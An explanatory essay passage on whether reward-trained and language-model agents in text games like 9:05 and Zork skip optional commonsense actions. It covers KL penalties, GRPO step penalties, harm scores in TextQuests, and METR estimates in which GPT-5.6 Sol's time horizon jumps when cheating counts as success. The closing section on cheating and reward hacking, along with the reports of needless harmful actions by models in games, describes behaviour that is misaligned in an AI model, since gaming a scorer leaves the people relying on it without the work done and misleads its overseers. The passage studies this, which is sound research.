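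In Diplomacy, an agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, the agent scored about 5 per cent more than one that searched with no penalty, and it also predicted human moves better. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore improved the score, perhaps because the agent had to anticipate opponents who played like people. In *9:05*, the agent is alone in a house and has no opponents to anticipate, so one shouldn't expect the same gain.

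The Diplomacy results also address the worry that a sensible start wears off during training. Jacob and colleagues tested two earlier agents trained by playing against themselves. The one that started from scratch predicted 29.1 per cent of human moves, and the one that started from human play predicted 37.8 per cent. They consider both results poor. Starting from human play had some lasting effect, but the penalty preserved much more human behaviour because it applied to every decision. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) later used the same penalty within reinforcement learning.

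Nobody seems to have published a test of this penalty in text games. One obstacle is the shortage of data. The chess models each learned from about 10 million games, while the ClubFloyd collection has only a few hundred transcripts. A model of human play in *9:05* would have to rely almost entirely on what people do in other games. CALM is already a model of this kind, and a researcher could use its probabilities as $\pi_0$, not just its list of candidate commands.

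The other obstacle, which also limits CALM, is that people don't behave in games as they do at home. Records of successful play can be even worse. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues added transcripts from programs that play perfectly to an agent with a RoBERTa conscience, the agent's harm score rose from 1.48 to 2.16. In *9:05*, an agent anchored to players' records might learn to leave the Pop-Tart on the counter, as Cobbett did.

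## Do agents built on large language models still take such shortcuts?

Large language models learn about everyday routines from their training text before they play any game. When Peng and colleagues asked ChatGPT, without training it on *9:05*, what someone would do before work, it mentioned showers, coffee and brushing teeth. It already had much of the knowledge that earlier researchers had tried to supply with databases and stories, but an agent with this knowledge may still not act on it.

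A language model can play a text game from a prompt, reading instructions and the game's text and then typing commands, without any training on that game's reward. If such a model walks past the Pop-Tart, it can't have learned to do so from the points for winning. The cause might be the wording of the prompt, a habit picked up from transcripts of other games, or earlier training on tasks such as maths problems, where only the final answer counted.

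Researchers can also train the model further by reinforcement learning on the game's score. They need this training to test whether pursuing reward removes common sense the model already has.

### Twenty-five games from a prompt

In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models play 25 Infocom games, using the files and moral labels from Jiminy Cricket. They told each model in the prompt that its goal was to finish the game. Before every command, the model received the whole history of its play. It could enter up to 500 commands and return to any earlier point, like reloading a saved game.

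Phan and colleagues marked checkpoints that a player must pass to finish each game, and measured progress as the share that a model reached. They didn't use the games' own points because those often reward exploring more than advancing the story. Each model played once without help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets in the prompt. Harm is the total severity of a model's harmful actions in a game, averaged over the 25 games. The table shows six of the 22 models.

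| Model | Progress, no hints | Harm, no hints | Progress, hints | Harm, hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 17.2 | 70.0% | 21.8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 19.1 | 68.0% | 22.1 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 30.4 | 61.4% | 31.4 | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 18.7 | 60.4% | 17.2 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 15.9 | 60.6% | 25.6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 15.4 | 23.8% | 23.0 | 0 |

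No model finished any game without the hint booklets. The booklets nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, so much of what it lacked was puzzle-specific knowledge that everyday common sense wouldn't have supplied. For example, one hint for *Zork I* explains that a green bubble lights up when the dam's control panel is active.

Even with access to every hint, GPT-5 finished only 5 of 25 games. Phan and colleagues trace many of the remaining failures to memory. A game's history could grow past 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and as it grew, models began to make mistakes about what they had done. In *Zork I*, they recalled dropping a matchbook in the studio when they had dropped it in another room. They also became more likely to repeat old commands instead of making a new plan.

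The models also had trouble navigating. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just typed. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a summary of the same benchmark, adds that all the leading models struggled in the maze in *Zork I*. The models that got stuck on the cliff probably know that the way down is the reverse of the way up, but they fail to keep track of the route.

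These scores are for models from 2025, and newer models are better at some of this. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a custom game with ten rooms, three keys and a room that the player rotates with a crank. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to solve it, with the help of software the game's author built around the model. The model is unlikely to have memorised a solution, because the author wrote the game from scratch, but the map is small compared with those in Infocom's games.

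TextQuests can't detect whether a model skips optional commonsense actions, such as eating breakfast. Its checkpoints cover only what a player needs to do to finish, so a model that ignored every optional action would not score any lower.

### Harm that doesn't buy progress

The harm scores are the closest TextQuests comes to measuring shortcuts. A model that steals or kills to get past a puzzle faster is taking the kind of shortcut that the robot at the pharmacy had an incentive to take. If most of the harm came from such shortcuts, it should rise with progress.

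Phan and colleagues let five of the models continue from 500 to 800 commands. In those last 300 commands, GPT-5, playing without hints, gained only 3.4 percentage points of progress, while its harm rose from 17.2 to 26.2. That is about 3 points per hundred commands, roughly the same rate as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.2 percentage points of progress, while its harm rose from 15.9 to 39.8, more than twice as fast as in the first 500 commands.

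So the harm mostly built up over time, even when the models made no progress. A model that is stuck and keeps attacking the same character would produce this pattern. A model might also try violent options because it can undo them. Phan and colleagues count every harmful action, apparently including those the model later reversed.

The results with hints suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Hints increased progress for all 22 models but harm for only 15. The model o3 made almost twice as much progress with hints as without them, and did slightly less harm. Each model played each game only once in each setting, so small differences in harm may be due to chance.

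The expert walkthroughs in Jiminy Cricket finished the games with an average harm score of 14.12, while GPT-5 had a harm score of 17.2 after passing little more than a third of the checkpoints. The two studies may not count harm the same way, since the earlier figure covers only harm to others. Still, much of GPT-5's harm appears to have been unnecessary for finishing the games. In MACHIAVELLI, by contrast, training an agent to collect points raised both its score and its violations.

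### Zork and the missing lantern

In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) tested chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on *Zork I*, in 40 runs of up to 500 moves. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of the 350 points, and the models averaged less than 10 per cent of the total. Adding detailed advice from the game's manual to the prompt made no difference, and turning on extended thinking didn't help either.

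Gerrits blames a lack of *metacognition*, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. In the clearest example, ChatGPT opened the mailbox at the start of the game, read the leaflet, and several times returned later to open the empty mailbox again. It got stuck in long series of similar commands, and unlike Claude it never gave up. The chatbots also repeated mistakes from earlier runs. They had access to their previous chats, but Gerrits notes that they may not have used them.

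Gerrits says any human player would remember having opened the mailbox. That is probably true, but the study included no human players, and the chatbots' scores look less poor when compared with people's. Among Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's ten first-time players, the most common score was about 40 points. The chatbots' average was a little lower, and Claude's best score was about level with those of the top two players. However, the conditions weren't identical, and the chatbots had probably read about *Zork* during training, which those players may not have done.

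The best candidate for a failure of common sense comes from one run in the maze. Claude dropped objects to mark its path, which is sensible when every room has the same description. But one of those objects was its lantern, and Claude later walked into a dark area with no source of light.

A person exploring underground would normally keep the lantern, so dropping it could suggest that Claude lacked commonsense knowledge. But Claude presumably knew what a lantern was for, and may have failed to plan far enough ahead to see that it would need one. The transcript doesn't show which explanation is right. It might have helped to ask Claude, just before it dropped the lantern, what would happen if it went on without a light.

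The maze also shows how hard it is to tell reasoning from memory in such a well-known game. In its written reasoning, Claude mentions that the maze in *Zork I* "has a specific solution", then proposes to try directions systematically, as if the solution were unknown.

Gerrits also judges play purely by whether it helps the player win. One example of poor play in the study is failing to kill a monster while it lies stunned and unarmed, but a person might hesitate to kill it for reasons unrelated to metacognition.

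### Finishing the task without learning the house

An agent that goes straight for its goal may learn little about the place it passes through. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* with a method called Task2Quiz. They generated 30 maps in TextWorld, with locked doors, containers and useless extra keys. An agent first carried out tasks that together covered the reachable rooms and objects. Then it took a quiz about where things were, how the rooms connected, which key fitted which lock, and whether particular objects were locked or open.

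GPT-5.1 completed 69 per cent of the tasks and answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, completed 34 per cent of the tasks but answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that success at a task does not reliably show what an agent knows about its surroundings.

The scoring may exaggerate that conclusion. When a question is about a fact the agent never had the chance to observe, the correct response is that it can't be answered. An agent that fails early and sees little will face more of these questions. Qwen3-32B could therefore have gained marks by saying that a question couldn't be answered, where GPT-5.1 had to remember something.

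GPT-5.1 did best on questions about location, answering 63 per cent correctly. It did worst, with 36 per cent, on hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, which an agent can usually learn only by trying to open the box. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers optimise agents to finish tasks in few steps, so the agents have little incentive to look around.

This would be similar to the skipped breakfast. Opening a box that the task doesn't require takes a command and earns nothing, so an agent under pressure to be quick has a reason to leave it shut. But Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing what an agent was trained to do. The explanation is also hard to establish from their quiz, because they designed the scoring not to penalize an agent for things it hadn't explored. A low mark could just as well mean that the agent forgot what it had seen, or guessed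 when it should have said it didn't know.

Liu and colleagues compared agents that kept their full history in the prompt with agents that used separate memory systems, which store selected or summarised information. All three models in this comparison completed more tasks with the full history. GLM-4.6's success rate, for example, fell from 61 per cent with the full history to between 39 and 51 per cent with the memory systems. Liu and colleagues think the summaries dropped details the agent later needed.

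### Language models in 9:05

In *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, an article on the personal blog Entropic Thoughts, 17 prompted language models played *9:05* and three other games. Each model had 40 turns. A program searched the game's output for phrases that appear when the player does certain things, and counted each one as an achievement. The models weren't told about the achievements.

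The article lists thirteen actions for *9:05*, including answering the phone, taking off the watch, entering the shower, putting on clean clothes and getting into the car. Scores ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 86 per cent for Grok 4. The differences near the top mean little, because most of the models played only once. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played *9:05* six more times, it scored between 53 and 86 per cent.

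Five of the models almost certainly took a shower, although this is a rough inference because the article gives only each model's total. These five scored at least 80 per cent, which is twelve achievements if the list had fifteen. Most of the percentages fit a list of that length, so the final list was probably slightly longer than the printed one. In Cadre's original, a player who doesn't wash can't leave the house or put on the clean clothes, and could hardly collect twelve achievements.

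This is evidence that they could solve the puzzle of leaving the house. It doesn't show that they would have washed if they hadn't needed to. The printed list also doesn't include eating the Pop-Tart, which is optional in the original.

One mistake in the experiment was again a memory error. Claude 4 Opus got back into the car to fetch a wallet it was already carrying. The detour used up turns, and Opus finished with 73 per cent.

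The prompt may also influence how a model treats optional actions. Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)*, from December 2025, explains that each turn's prompt includes questions about the model's goals and the puzzles it has yet to solve. Without these questions, most models fixated on some insignificant part of the game and stopped making progress. The questions help measure how far a model can get, but they keep directing its attention to whatever moves the game forward, so a model that skipped breakfast might have eaten it if the prompt had left them out.

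*GLM 5.2 playing text adventures* later used the same benchmark to compare a newer model, GLM 5.2, with Gemini 3 Flash. Each model made 17 attempts across five games, including five attempts at *9:05*. GLM 5.2 earned 15 per cent fewer achievements overall, but the post gives no separate result for *9:05*.

In a comment under that post, its author explains that the benchmark leaves out *Zork* because the models' training data contains so many copies of its walkthroughs. *9:05* has been available for more than twenty-five years, and reviews and walkthroughs describe it in detail, so models may also have learned its ending from their training data.

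A model that recognises the game may know that its character is a burglar and that there is a body under the bed, so the sensible plan is to leave the house quickly. It would skip breakfast because of this knowledge, but its transcript might look just like that of an agent that had learned from the reward to skip breakfast.

A test of optional actions would therefore need an unfamiliar game. The game could keep the same rooms in the house but have a different story and no corpse.

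### Training a language model on the score

None of these experiments involved training the model on the score. Aissi and colleagues did train models this way, and the models became much better at the tidying games of TextWorld Commonsense. But those games give points for every object the player puts in its usual place, so the models learned to act more sensibly because doing so earned points. The result doesn't show how training affects whether models take sensible actions that earn nothing.

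Mujtaba and colleagues' comparison also doesn't show how training on reward changes a language model's behavior. On ten of the MACHIAVELLI games, Llama 2, playing from a prompt, committed far fewer violations than an agent trained on reward. However, the trained agent was a DRRN, a different kind of network, so researchers can't attribute the gap to training alone. They would need to test the same language model before and after training on reward.

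Whether to expect shortcuts depends on how the training treats extra steps. Suppose a language model that usually showers and eats breakfast trains on Peng and colleagues' version of *9:05*, where a win is worth 5 points. If there is no discount or step penalty, a win earns the same with or without breakfast, so the reward wouldn't favor dropping the routine. Agents trained from scratch would probably learn the short route even under these conditions.

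Even a tiny step penalty can change this. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, the model attempts the same task several times. The method subtracts the group's average return from each attempt's return, then usually divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the returns vary. If attempt $i$ has return $G_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{G_i - \text{mean}(G)}{\text{sd}(G)}$$

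Suppose all eight attempts in a group win, four in 7 steps and four in 16. With a penalty of 0.1 points per step, the returns are 4.3 and 3.4. The average is 3.85 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the short attempts get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. If the penalty is only 0.01 points per step, the returns are 4.93 and 4.84. The difference and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantages are again +1 and −1.

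Even a penalty of 0.01, which a designer might think too small to matter, can have a large effect. Once the model wins every time, only the penalty separates one attempt's score from another's, and the method scales up that difference.

While the model still loses some games, the penalty hardly registers. If one of the sixteen-step attempts had failed and earned nothing, the advantages with the small penalty would be:

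| Attempt | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Short win (four) | 4.93 | +0.40 |
| Win with the full routine (three) | 4.84 | +0.35 |
| Loss (one) | 0 | −2.64 |

Training would then encourage the routine almost as strongly as the shortcut. A researcher who checked the model at this stage might find it washing and eating as usual, and conclude that the reward had not changed its habits. Training would strongly discourage breakfast only later, after the model had mastered the game.

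A strong habit would also delay the change. If the model takes the shortcut in 1 per cent of its attempts, a group of eight attempts includes at least one shortcut about 8 per cent of the time. The other groups provide no evidence that leaving early earns more reward, although training on them may still reward the model for doing the routine in fewer steps.

Training of this kind often includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Jacob and colleagues used the same penalty in Diplomacy, but with records of human play as the reference instead of a language model's starting behaviour. Using the language model avoids the need for human transcripts, which are scarce, because the model's behaviour comes from ordinary text. How well the penalty preserves the routine depends on its size, λ, relative to the reward the agent loses by following the routine.

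Suppose the original model follows the routine 80 per cent of the time, like the people in the earlier example. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trained model would again follow it 44 per cent of the time at λ = 1, but only about once in three million games at λ = 0.1. With no discount or step penalty, following the routine wouldn't reduce the total reward, so the rate would stay at 80 per cent even with a small λ.

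These calculations assume that training finds the best policy and that the model chooses once between two routes through the morning. A real model chooses each command separately, so it might shower but skip the Pop-Tart, or learn to do both more efficiently.

### When cheating counts as success

Outside games, a language model's measured ability can depend heavily on whether the scorer accepts cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider either figure robust.

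The difference between the figures shows that a capable model can score well without doing what people wanted. If a scorer accepts cheating, training only on that score gives even a fully informed agent no reason to avoid cheating, so the problem is a gap in the objective.

But cheating is closer to reward hacking than to skipping a shower. The agent in *9:05* still got to work, whereas a model that cheats hasn't done the task. The agent was also able to shower, while GPT-5.6 Sol may have cheated on some tasks that it couldn't have completed honestly. If so, it lacked the ability as well as the incentive to do them properly.

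The second estimate is about 24 times the first, but that ratio doesn't measure how often the model cheated either. METR estimates the horizon from results across many tasks, so changing how it scores a few of the longest ones can change the estimate a lot.

An evaluation of one finished model also can't show where the tendency came from. Reinforcement learning on scores is a plausible cause, but confirming that would require comparing versions of the model with and without that training. Even then, counting how often the model cheats wouldn't show whether it had stopped taking harmless, unrewarded actions such as eating breakfast, because a model could cheat and still take them.
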